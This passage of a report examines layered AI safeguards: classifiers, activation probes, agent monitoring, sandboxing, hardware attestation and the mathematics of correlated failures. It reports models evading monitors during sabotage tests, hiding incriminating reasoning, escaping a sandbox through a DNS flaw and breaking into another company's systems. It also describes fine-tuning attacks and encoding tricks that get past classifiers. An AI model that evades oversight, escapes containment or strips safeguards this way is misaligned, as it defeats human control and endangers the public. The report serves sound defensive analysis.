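OpenAI has deployed this layer in all its recent models and tests it separately from its other safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because the prompts are unusually hard. They also don't account for an attacker who keeps trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of failing, a model that refused 91.5% of requests would refuse ten in a row only about 41%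 of the time. OpenAI therefore runs a stricter test in which an automated attacker adjusts its approach after each answer, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt.

It normally takes more training to change what a model refuses. OpenAI partly avoided this with Astra by training the model to have an adjustable refusal boundary. If the company flags an account as high risk, the model refuses a broader range of requests from that user.

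### Classifiers and probes

Classifiers are separate programs that check the user's question, the model's answer or both. A developer can retrain one, or make it stricter, without changing the main model. A stricter classifier stops more attacks but also more legitimate work. OpenAI warned Astra's users that its checks might slow or stop defensive security work, and even tasks that did not appear directly related to cybersecurity.

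A classifier that reads one exchange at a time is also easy to mislead, because a user can split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions and ask them in different conversations. OpenAI responded by letting Astra's safeguards consider more than one conversation. The company also searches past activity for misuse that the live checks missed, though by then the user already has the answer.

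Probes classify a model's internal activity instead of its words. For each fragment of text, a model computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Developers collect activations from harmful and harmless examples and train a small classifier, the probe, to tell them apart. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds little computation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes probes that run on every fragment a model generates. Each probe is trained on one model's activations, so a new model needs new probes.

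A probe alone is too crude to justify stopping anything important, so OpenAI uses it to decide what deserves a closer look. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* sets out the process as it stood in October 2026:

1. Probes tuned to catch as much as possible flag suspicious activity, at the price of false alarms.
2. An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools, looking for deception or unauthorised actions.
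3. If the reviewer is suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events. It can check what the original task was and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence.

The reviewer also receives a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag, which lets OpenAI estimate how much the probes miss. If the reviewer finds two real problems in that sample, for example, the probes have probably missed about 40 in total. Some sensitive activity goes straight to the reviewer, including the largest reinforcement learning runs and internal work by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

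This monitoring is expensive. In August, OpenAI put the cost at roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models were using.

The reviewer's evidence includes the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The reviewer can use this to catch a plan early, but the model under suspicion is writing part of the evidence. OpenAI found Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what appears in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage unnoticed, it sometimes got past the monitors. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. Even so, they suggest that a monitor can become less reliable when it is used on a new model, even if the monitor itself hasn't changed.

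### Rules on actions and network isolation

Some software layers do not judge intent. An allowlist, for example, lists the addresses an agent may contact and blocks the rest. Such a rule gives the same result every time, and a clever argument cannot change it. But like a chip, it cannot distinguish legitimate from malicious use of a permitted action. If the rule lets an agent upload files to a storage site, the agent can use that permission to back up data or to steal it.

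In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published voluntary practices for companies that train and test highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they recommend giving an agent access only to what its task needs, using a strict allowlist and sending all permitted traffic through a monitored gateway. They single out any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unobserved. They also recommend planting "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent reaches somewhere it shouldn't.

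OpenAI's agents work under a check called auto-review, which can deny a command. After a denial, the agent can stop or look for a safer method, but it can also retry a similar command or exploit a badly configured check. In OpenAI's tests of this situation, Astra never tried to get around the denial. OpenAI later cautioned that the absence of observed failures in its alignment results does not establish reliability in other settings. One reason is that a model may recognise that it is being tested.

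Network isolation limits the damage an agent can do if it ignores the rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three barriers around models in training. A sandbox restricts what the model's programs may do, a virtual machine separates them from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has its strongest models attack these barriers continuously to find gaps.

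Isolation is the software safeguard most like a physical barrier, but a single wrong setting can defeat it. In September, a model in training used a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the internet's address system, to gain limited internet access. Isolation is also unsuitable for the many products that need to be online, such as agents that book flights.

OpenAI has also built a switch that can stop a model from outside. It halts a research job's further output within 35 seconds of someone giving the command, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post. The switch is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if the research team has not built its own.

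### Choosing layers for each stage

During training, OpenAI knows least about how a model will behave, so it depends heavily on sandboxing and monitoring. Once employees and customers use the model for real work, the model needs access to files and the internet, so isolation has to loosen. OpenAI then relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls around the product.

OpenAI continues to monitor Astra after release, checking all of its tool use outside the company for unauthorised behaviour. If the monitor interrupts a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before continuing. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. OpenAI does not treat the monitor as a substitute for good training, and aims for later models never to trigger it.

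The choice of layers needs justification, which other industries provide with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear power do not face. By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

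The September guidelines ask for evidence on three subjects:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should find and repair training tasks that reward cheating, using both AI agents and human reviewers. The automated graders that score a model's work should not see its reasoning. If they did, training could teach the model to write reasoning that pleases the grader, and the monitors would lose a source of evidence. Developers should also track how often a model recognises a test.
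- **Containment.** Developers should attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model, and do the same to every service the model could reach. They should keep records of what agents did in storage that nobody can overwrite, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains.
- **Monitoring.** A live system should catch as many known kinds of misbehaviour as possible and alert someone on call. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the training run should pause automatically.

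Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case then has to write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it. Senior leaders review the result, and each of them can veto the training run, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The rules are demanding as written, but everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to train the model. The guidelines do call for auditors to have enough access to check the safety case. They apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't cover a customer's use of the finished model.

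Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI's accounts of its own systems. It is fairly good evidence of which layers the company says it has deployed, but much weaker evidence of how well they perform.

### How quickly software can change

On-chip controls may take years to develop and spread, but software safeguards can change with each new model. OpenAI has strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with every launch since February 2026, when it first released a model it treated as highly capable in that field. It added probes for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6, then focused on better refusals and longer context for Astra.

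Developers can also respond to dangers they did not foresee. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when employees tried out a model for long-running tasks, it failed in ways the company's earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions. It then restored limited access.

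Large changes still take time. OpenAI began rebuilding its research environment after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to the new environment. Its largest planned training run did not restart until 28 August.

Frequent revision also creates risks. A new version can reintroduce a vulnerability that an older one had fixed, so OpenAI reruns every jailbreak from earlier rounds of testing. Anyone who gains the power to issue updates can use it to weaken the safeguards.

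### When someone else runs the model

Most of these layers work only while the developer, or someone who shares its aims, operates the machine. Classifiers, probes, action rules and network boundaries are separate from the weights, so an administrator can switch them off and a thief can copy the weights without them.

The same is true of open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed versions on ordinary computers, where no cloud company can monitor them. Users can install new filters, but nothing forces them to. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that suitable safeguards may differ between open-weight models and those that customers use through a company's servers.

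Refusal training is copied along with the weights, but it is easy to remove by fine-tuning, or briefly training the model further on new examples. Gomes cites experiments in which Qi and colleagues compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with as few as ten harmful examples and for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so keeping weights secret is not enough if customers can retrain the model without proper checks. Gomes also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that a few dozen examples could remove safeguards in minutes.

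Refusals are fragile because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. The training mostly changes when the model uses it, so an attacker only has to reverse that change.

Filtering the training data gives longer-lasting protection because it leaves much less knowledge for an attacker to recover. Models filtered by O'Brien and colleagues resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats, whereas safeguards added after training had typically failed within several hundred steps. This is a substantial improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used in the original training. An attacker with more text and computing power could go further, or could give the model the missing documents to read. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with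 supplied documents.

Chip-level rules would have trouble preventing someone from training a model to stop refusing requests. Gomes suggests that hardware could keep signed logs of training runs and cap the computing power available to unapproved work. However, fine-tuning on ten examples takes so few operations that it would fit under almost any practical cap. A log could show that someone had retrained the model, but an inspector would still have to test the model to learn whether it had stopped refusing.

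## Why combine the two, and how would a combined system work?

The argument for pairing hardware and software controls is that each makes up for the other's weaknesses:

1. Hardware controls are hard to remove, because they stay in the chip whoever owns it.
2. Hardware controls are slow to change and cannot interpret what a computation means.
3. Software controls can interpret a request, and developers can revise them quickly.
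4. Software controls are easy to remove for anyone who runs the machine.
5. Hardware should therefore keep the software controls in place and limit the damage when they make a mistake.

Under this conclusion, hardware has to show which software is running and limit damage. Cloud companies already sell trusted execution environments that can show which software is running. Limiting damage requires the chip itself to stop or slow down, and the mechanisms for this are still mostly designs.

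### Testing the premises

A control that is hard to remove can still be defeated. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists severe, unsolved security problems for checks built into AI chips. One is that security often reduces performance, and chip companies have good commercial reasons to prefer fast chips and early releases. In the recorded talk *flexHEG*, Davidad (David Dalrymple), who devised the original flexHEG concept, reverses the usual contrast between hardware and software controls. He says a US military research programme showed in the 2010s that engineers can write software with no exploitable bugs, but he is less sure that anyone can protect hardware against physical and electromagnetic attacks. His claim about software covers programs whose correctness engineers can prove mathematically, and nobody has such a proof for a classifier that learned its task from examples.

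A guarantee processor's circuits are slow to change, but it could load new rules much more often. Those rules could use only the measurements and switches already on the chip. The argument that hardware cannot judge meaning is stronger. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) separates facts from their meaning: attestation can establish which model ran and how much computation it used, but someone still has to decide whether the result was harmful.

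Software can make that judgement, but sometimes does so poorly. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) found that Llama Guard 3, a freely available safety classifier, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test, and 41% of its alarms were false. Keeping such a classifier in place does nothing about the unsafe content it misses.

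Operators and thieves can easily remove software controls, but a chatbot customer cannot delete the classifier behind the chatbot. Hardware protection therefore adds the most where the operator is not trusted. An essay from IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that there are many cheap ways to tamper with monitoring unless security is grounded in hardware. Its author also worked on the flexHEG reports, so the essay is not independent support for them.

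### Proving that a safeguard is running

One way to join the two kinds of control is to have the hardware attest that the approved software is running. Jin and colleagues built a prototype for cases where a developer advertises a safety filter and then secretly changes it or switches it off. It works in four steps:

1. The developer puts a public program containing the filter into a trusted execution environment, which records the program's fingerprint.
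2. The developer loads a private AI agent, and the program passes the agent's inputs and outputs through the filter. The agent's design stays secret.
3. When the agent answers a user, the hardware signs a statement containing the program's fingerprint and another fingerprint computed from the question and answer.
4. The user checks the signature and compares both fingerprints with their own calculations.

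The fingerprint of the question and answer ties the proof to a single exchange, so the developer cannot attach an old proof to a new answer.

Jin and colleagues simulated attacks by changing the filter's code in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the answer in 100. The checks caught every change. These trials show that the cryptography works as intended, but they did not include physical attacks. Users also still have to trust Amazon, whose cloud hardware ran the prototype. The protected environment made the filters and responses 25% to 38% slower. It also needed a machine that cost about 18 times as much per hour as a basic one, mainly because the protected program needs a lot of memory.

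The researchers warn developers not to advertise this as proof of safety. Because the filter is public, a dishonest developer can study it and find inputs that get past it. An agent that can run its own commands inside the protected environment might also bypass the filter.

A signed proof is also of no help unless someone cares about it. A user who wants reliable financial advice can reject an answer that arrives without proof, but a user who wants help with a cyberattack would be glad the filter was missing. Petrie and Aarne similarly note that trusted execution environments can verify how someone used a chip but cannot stop them from running different software without the checks. Attestation therefore restrains an operator only if something the operator needs depends on it.

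### Making the weights depend on the safeguard

The model weights are an obvious candidate for protection. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude developer Anthropic, describes a design for running a model so that the cloud company hosting it cannot read the weights.

The design keeps the weights in encrypted storage and the decryption key in a separate key service. When the program that will run the model starts inside a trusted execution environment, it sends the key service a temporary public key and a signed attestation containing the program's fingerprint. If the fingerprint belongs to an approved program, the service encrypts the decryption key with that public key and sends it back. Only the program inside the trusted execution environment can then unlock the weights.

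This design is meant to provide confidentiality and does not require a classifier that blocks harmful answers. But if the approved program included one, an operator who removed it would lose access to the weights, so the hardware would be a practical way to keep the software in place.

The parties also need to know what the approved program does, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend making the source code available to everyone involved. They also suggest a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the code separately and should get an identical file. If the files match, nobody has added instructions during compilation.

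Much of the necessary technology is already on sale. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer trusted execution environments, and Nvidia's H100 has its own. Scaling up to the largest models is harder, because they run on many accelerators and the design does not cover the connections between them. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported that Nvidia's early release worked within one server but not yet across several.

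Pattern Labs and Anthropic also list many ways such a system could fail. A bug might let an attacker run code inside the protected program without changing the fingerprint taken at launch. And if a developer fixes a flaw but the key service still accepts the earlier program, an attacker can start that version and exploit the flaw to reach the weights. The list of approved fingerprints must therefore be updated promptly whenever the software changes.

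This partly undermines the claim that software can change quickly. Each new version of a protected classifier has a new fingerprint, so the parties must inspect, rebuild and approve it again. Engineers could leave the program unchanged and load the classifier as data, but then the attestation would have to cover that data too. Urgent fixes take longer when more parties have to approve them.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a more ambitious version, called controlled deployment, in which a model runs only on specified flexHEG devices and only with its required safeguards. Davidad suggests that these chips could also let people use a model but not fine-tune it, which would block the cheapest way to remove its refusal training. Both ideas are only designs, and neither helps once someone has a readable copy of the weights on an ordinary chip.

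Both proposals also discuss giving the recipient access that nobody can later revoke. This would reassure a country that relied on a foreign model, since the supplier could not threaten a shutdown to gain leverage. But irrevocable access conflicts with a licence that an authority can decline to renew, so the designers would have to choose which to prioritise.

### Updating the rules on a finished chip

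The other way to combine the two kinds of control is to put updatable rules into fixed hardware. In flexHEG, the guarantee processor accepts new rules only if enough authorised parties have signed them. If five governments oversee the chips, for example, the processor could require three valid signatures. It computes the update's fingerprint, checks each signature against a list of authorised signers, and ignores duplicates.

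Different changes could need different levels of support. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a large majority to replace the whole system and a smaller one to adjust a number within a set range. An update could also change who approves later updates. Davidad sees this as a way for one or a few countries to start the scheme and let others join without replacing the chips.

An owner who dislikes a new rule might not install it. This is acceptable if the chip only has to prove which rules it follows, because the proof shows the version number. To enforce a rule, Petrie and Aarne combine updates with expiring licences. Each licence states the oldest version of the rules that the chip may use, and the guarantee processor blocks the accelerator if its rules are older than that or its licence has expired. The licence does not need an internet connection, because it can arrive by any channel, including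 a data diode, which lets data in but not out.

The length of the licence determines how long an owner can ignore a new rule. The flexHEG reports use three months as an example, which would be too long in an emergency. Davidad wants updates to be possible perhaps every ten minutes, so that an authority could respond to an AI catastrophe. However, an owner could block the updates, so a ten-minute cycle would enforce rules quickly only if the chip also stopped soon after updates ceased to arrive. A broken connection could then shut down a data centre whose owner had obeyed the rules.

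The same power could be used for surveillance or coercion. To address this, Davidad proposes letting the authority decide only which computations may run, under publicly disclosed rules. The owner would keep control of who can read or alter the data, regardless of later updates.

Chandra and colleagues combine slow decisions and fast enforcement in a formal model. People affected by an AI agent periodically decide whether it may keep running. Their decision produces a signed licence that names the model, its computing budget and an expiry date. A fast process on the chip then measures each use and stops the agent when the budget runs out, without contacting anyone. The model expresses the computing budget, β, in a short formula:

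β = D × min(Γ, ρ)

D is 1 if the agent has permission to run and 0 if it doesn't. ρ is the amount of computation the agent is allotted based on its public support, and Γ is a safety ceiling that outside evaluators set and the hardware enforces. The agent's computation budget cannot exceed Γ, however popular the agent is.

Support depends more on the number of backers than on their wealth. The model adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total. Five supporters who each contribute 4 units together count for 100, while one opponent who contributes 36 counts for 36.

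This is a mathematical model, and nobody has built the whole system. Chandra and colleagues say that hardware to enforce such budgets is at the prototype stage, but *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) reports that enforcement mechanisms are still largely policy proposals. The model also excludes catastrophic and irreversible harm, and its designers consider general-purpose chatbots a poor fit for it. The useful part for frontier AI is that the model separates a slow decision about permission from a fast limit on the chip.

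### A classifier is removed: a worked example

Suppose a developer lets a data-centre company in another country serve its model on 1,000 accelerators under a 90-day licence. The accelerators have guarantee processors, and the weights are encrypted.

1. The developer, the operator and the licensing authority approve a program that sends every answer through a classifier. Each compiles the program and gets the same fingerprint. They may all overlook the same weakness in the classifier.
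2. The program starts, attests to its fingerprint and receives the key to the weights. The guarantee processors check the licence and let the accelerators run. Some harmful answers get through because the classifier misses them.
3. On day 20, the operator deletes the classifier to make the service faster, and restarts the program. Nothing happens until the altered program asks for the key.
4. The fingerprint no longer matches, so attestation fails and the key service refuses the request. The altered program has only encrypted weights and cannot answer anyone. But if the operator has already obtained a readable copy, it can load that copy and serve unfiltered answers.
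5. The authority learns of the failed attestation and asks for an explanation. It cannot yet tell deliberate removal from a badly managed software update. If the operator has a readable copy, the unfiltered service continues during the investigation.
6. On day 90, the authority does not renew the licence. The guarantee processors stop all 1,000 accelerators, whatever software they are running. The operator may have provided unfiltered answers for 70 days, and can still move its copy to older chips that need no licence.

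Steps 1 to 4 mostly use existing technology, though it may not yet work at this scale. Step 6 needs guarantee processors that can stop an accelerator, and these exist only as designs. Without them, the system can withhold the key but cannot stop an operator who already has the weights.

The authority could shorten the 70-day gap by issuing shorter licences or by sending an emergency rule that the operator could not ignore. Under Gomes's gentler approach, a missed check-in would restrict a chip's capabilities instead of shutting it down at once. Chandra and colleagues also prefer a pause and review to an instant off-switch. Both approaches protect honest operators from mistakes but give dishonest operators more time.

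A more careful operator could leave the classifier in place and put its own software in front of the approved program to translate harmful requests into a code that the model understands but the classifier does not recognise. The fingerprint would still match, so the key service would release the key, and the authority would have no technical reason to refuse a new licence. Preventing this would require a better classifier or someone to examine how customers use the service.

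### Which layers back each other up?

The worked example concerns a dishonest operator. The table below compares the layers across all four sources of danger and splits weight theft and rule-breaking by chip owners into two cases each. Its hardware entries include both existing technology and designs.

| Danger | Software layers | Hardware layers | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for harmful help | Training-data filter, refusal training, classifiers | None that interprets the request; attestation can keep a classifier in place | Software layers are redundant with one another |
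| Hacker or employee tries to copy the weights | Access rules, network isolation | Weights that only an attested program can decrypt | Hardware and software are partly redundant |
| Thief runs a readable copy | Training-data filter limits what the model knows | Licences limit which chips can run | Complementary |
| Chip owner exceeds a training limit | None that a hostile owner cannot remove | Operation count or cluster-size limit | Only hardware applies |
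| Chip owner smuggles chips abroad | None that a smuggler cannot leave off | Location check detects; expiring licence stops | Only hardware applies |
| Model acts outside its authorised scope | Action rules, monitoring, network isolation | Cap on computation | Software layers are partly redundant; hardware limits the scale |

Hardware and software controls clearly back each other up only when someone tries to copy the weights or the model itself tries to send them elsewhere. A network barrier might stop a copy from leaving, and encryption might make the copy useless if it gets out. In most other cases, one kind of control provides nearly all the protection.

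The hardware cap is a weak defence against a model acting outside its scope, because a damaging action may need very little computation. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* points out that earlier hardware proposals focus on people who should not have the chip and neglect the possibility that the model itself is the threat. It proposes a chip that runs AI at full speed until there is a reason to slow it down. For most kinds of misbehaviour, software would have to determine when to do so.

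Gomes matches five threats from open-weight models with controls based on hardware, software, institutions and legal liability. Gomes lists no software control for sanctions evasion. For large-scale misuse, such as cyberattacks, the only hardware control listed is a cap on unapproved computing, which would not affect a customer using an approved service. Gomes concludes that no single kind of control covers every threat.

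This is a good reason to have both layers, but the benefit is that they cover different threats. The claim that two layers are much safer than one usually relies on multiplying their miss rates, which makes sense only if both could stop the same event. Suppose a classifier misses one harmful request in ten, and a location check misses one smuggled chip in ten. A system with both still misses one in ten of each, whereas multiplying the rates would give one in a hundred.

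Attestation supports another layer, so it does not fit neatly into either category. It reduces the chance that someone has removed the classifier, but it does not catch requests that the classifier misses. A combined system could therefore make software controls more dependable against operators without changing the controls' accuracy.

Even hardware that enforces rules by itself depends on other measures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says chips that block rule violations would only partly duplicate its other verification methods. Before relying on such chips, governments would have to find the factories that make them, and perhaps older computing clusters, probably using satellite images and other non-technical methods.

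### Do the other layers need hardware beneath them?

Gomes makes a stronger claim, that without hardware verification the other layers rest on an "unverifiable foundation". This is reasonable when the verifier is an outsider who cannot visit the data centre or inspect its software. A remote regulator cannot tell whether a filter is running if the operator controls all the evidence.

Verifying software controls does not always require special hardware. A regulator with enough access can examine the code, question the staff and test the service. In principle, software could also provide proof. Zero-knowledge proofs, for example, let someone demonstrate that a computation followed certain rules without revealing its details, but IFP considers them far too expensive for AI at present.

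Some of the hardware evidence Gomes cites is also far below frontier scale. One proposed rule would tie the most capable models to specific approved installations, so that nobody could run a second copy. In support, Gomes cites Keyfort, a research system that can move a protected program to another device with 0.7 seconds of downtime, but that result applies to programs with at most 16 kilobytes of stored data. The largest AI models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, which take up millions of times as much space.

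Safety engineering offers a better argument for putting something simple beneath the AI. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) considers systems whose failures must be extremely rare, perhaps no more than one in a million uses. Testing alone cannot justify that much confidence. Engineers also need to understand how the system works inside, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning systems.

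They therefore recommend placing as little trust as possible in the AI parts and surrounding them with simpler systems that engineers can check thoroughly. A guard that uses AI would need another guard, and the chain of guards should end with a conventionally engineered system. They contrast this with trying to make the AI itself trustworthy through careful training and internal safeguards, though they see merit in both.

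A guard can only enforce a condition that someone has defined precisely. A limit on computation fits this requirement well, because a counter that stops at a fixed number of operations can enforce it without interpreting text. A rule such as "no help with weapons" does require interpretation, so an AI classifier could look for harmful content within the limit.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge a similar difficulty with self-driving cars, whose guards may need AI even to recognise other vehicles. Their argument also supports simple controls, whether in hardware or software. A short allowlist on a separate, well-protected computer could meet their standard better than a complicated guarantee processor. Hardware controls are better when the person who runs that computer cannot be trusted.

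### The case for inspection and better software first

Some safety gains do not need new chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors could classify workloads by reading large amounts of code. This raises privacy and security concerns but requires far less research than flexHEG. Greater access for inspectors can make up for less mature technology. Keeping the checks outside the chip also avoids the hardware security problems that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes.

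Supporters of hardware controls reply that inspectors can learn much less from visiting a data centre than from visiting a nuclear plant. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium enrichment to distinguish civilian fuel from weapons material. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that permitted and forbidden computations leave no comparable physical trace. This is a good objection if inspectors only look at the machines, but it is weaker if they can also read the code and rerun part of the work.

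Inspection requires the owner to reveal more, and inspectors have to know where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes flexHEG as promising partly because a sufficiently secure chip could enforce rules even in an unknown location. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect its most distinctive advantages to be in international governance, where rivals are least willing to open their data centres. They think software backed by existing trusted execution environments may be secure enough for domestic regulation.

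The hardware research would not be especially expensive. IFP proposed a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to produce a mature prototype that industry would then develop further. Petrie and Aarne suggest $10 million to $100 million for a version that works with leading accelerators. The years needed to install the hardware widely are a bigger drawback than the money.

Better software is a more urgent investment than new hardware for preventing misuse by customers, because no proposed chip can judge their requests without it. Inspection is a sensible first choice where a government can require companies to open their data centres and code. The case for new hardware is strongest for smuggled chips and for agreements between rivals, where neither software nor inspection works well.

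Work on software checks need not delay the hardware. Petrie and Aarne recommend developing automated checks in trusted execution environments before dedicated chips are ready. If those chips provide the same information about the workload, much of that work could carry over.

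## How much protection does a second layer add in theory?

Redundant layers could each stop the same danger, but multiplying their miss rates gives their combined miss rate only if they fail independently. If two layers each miss a tenth of harmful requests, together they would miss a hundredth when their failures are independent, a tenth when they miss the same requests, and none when they never miss the same request.

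Reliability researchers developed much of the theory for backup programs in systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants, where a shared bug could disable every copy. The same mathematics applies to AI safeguards, although attackers complicate it by looking for weaknesses that the layers share. The miss rates in the examples below are hypothetical.

### The joint miss rate

A layer's miss rate is the share of the cases it should stop that it lets through. The joint miss rate is the share that both layers let through. It depends on the two miss rates and the failure correlation, φ (phi), which measures how strongly the layers tend to miss the same cases.

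Call the miss rates p₁ and p₂ and the joint miss rate P. If the layers failed independently, P would equal p₁p₂, so the gap between P and p₁p₂ shows how much their misses coincide beyond chance. Dividing this gap by the standard deviations of the two layers' misses gives an ordinary correlation coefficient:

φ = (P − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Rearranging the equation gives the joint miss rate:

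P = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If both miss rates are 0.1, the square root is 0.09, so P = 0.01 + 0.09φ:

| Failure correlation (φ) | Joint miss rate | Share of the first layer's misses that the second layer stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.43 | About 0.049 | About 51% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 0.1 | None |

At a correlation of 0.43, almost five times as many harmful requests get through as multiplying the two layers' miss rates predicts. The second layer still halves the number that a single layer would miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that a second layer reduces successful attacks whenever it blocks anything that the first lets through.

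The correlation can be misleading when one layer is much better than the other. Suppose one misses 1% of cases and the other misses 10%, including everything the better layer misses. The weaker layer then adds nothing, yet φ is only about 0.30. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives the highest possible correlation when p₁ is the smaller miss rate:

φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

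A correlation of 0.30 can therefore mean anything from a modest overlap to a complete one, depending on the miss rates.

The formula also assumes that both layers judge the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that real safeguards often run in sequence, and one that rewrites a prompt changes what the next one receives. To find the miss rate of such a stack, an operator has to test all the layers together.

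### When one cause disables both layers

Some failures coincide because one event or weakness disables several layers at once, as the tsunami did at Fukushima. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A simple way to model it uses a single number, the beta factor (β), which is the share of each layer's failures that come from a cause it shares with the other layer. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 suggests this approach. For two layers with the same miss rate p, the joint rate is:

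P = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The term βp covers shared causes, and the squared term covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With β = 0.1, a tenth of each layer's failures have a shared cause:

| Each layer's miss rate | Joint rate if independent | Joint rate with β = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | About 100 |

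Shared causes account for a larger fraction of joint failures as the layers improve, because the squared term shrinks much faster than βp. When each layer misses one case in a thousand, that fraction is more than 99%. Adding a third layer with the same weakness would reduce the joint rate by less than 1%, while cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 would reduce it by about 89%.

For two layers with the same low miss rate, β and φ are almost equal. If each layer misses 0.1% of the time, even a correlation of 0.1 makes joint failure about a hundred times as common as it would be if the layers failed independently.

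The model holds β constant, which may be too optimistic when engineers improve the layers. If they fix only the faults unique to each layer, the shared faults remain and make up a growing proportion of the total. The joint miss rate then barely falls, even though each layer's own test results improve.

### Why separately built layers miss the same cases

Two layers can also miss the same cases without any shared event, because some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. They imagined a population of programmers and defined the difficulty of each input, θ (theta), as the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it.

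Suppose an engineer picks two programmers at random and keeps them apart. On any particular input, each program has the same chance θ of failing, and the chance that both fail is θ². Averaging over all the inputs gives:

P = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise it is positive, so separately written programs fail together more often, on average, than independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee thought it was probably unreasonable to expect uniform difficulty in most applications.

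Two similar coins illustrate the effect. Each has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, so independence would predict two tails in 25% of tosses. The true figure is 26% because both coins respond to the same conditions, even though neither affects the other.

Safeguards that struggle with the same requests behave like the coins, but the effect can be much larger. Suppose a tenth of harmful requests use an unfamiliar disguise. Two layers each miss 82% of the disguised requests and 2% of the rest, so each has an average miss rate of 0.1. Their joint miss rate is:

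0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 0.0676

This is almost seven times the 0.01 expected if the layers failed independently. The second layer adds little protection because the first has already stopped nearly all the easy requests. Of the requests that get past the first layer, 82% are disguised, and the second layer misses most of them too.

Adding more layers of this kind is inefficient. Ten would have a joint miss rate of about 0.014, and it would take twelve to do better than two independent layers.

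In a hypothetical example from Eckhardt and Lee, all the programs work correctly on about 99% of inputs, and the average program fails on 0.02% of inputs. A system runs five of the programs and accepts the majority answer. If failures were independent, the system would be more than 100,000 times as reliable as one program. Allowing for difficult inputs reduces the improvement to about a hundredfold. Hard cases weaken a safeguard stack in the same way, although one layer, rather than a majority, is enough to block a request.

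A low average miss rate is therefore no evidence that layers fail independently. In this model, whether they do depends on how unevenly the misses are spread across cases, which an average does not show.

### The case for unlike layers

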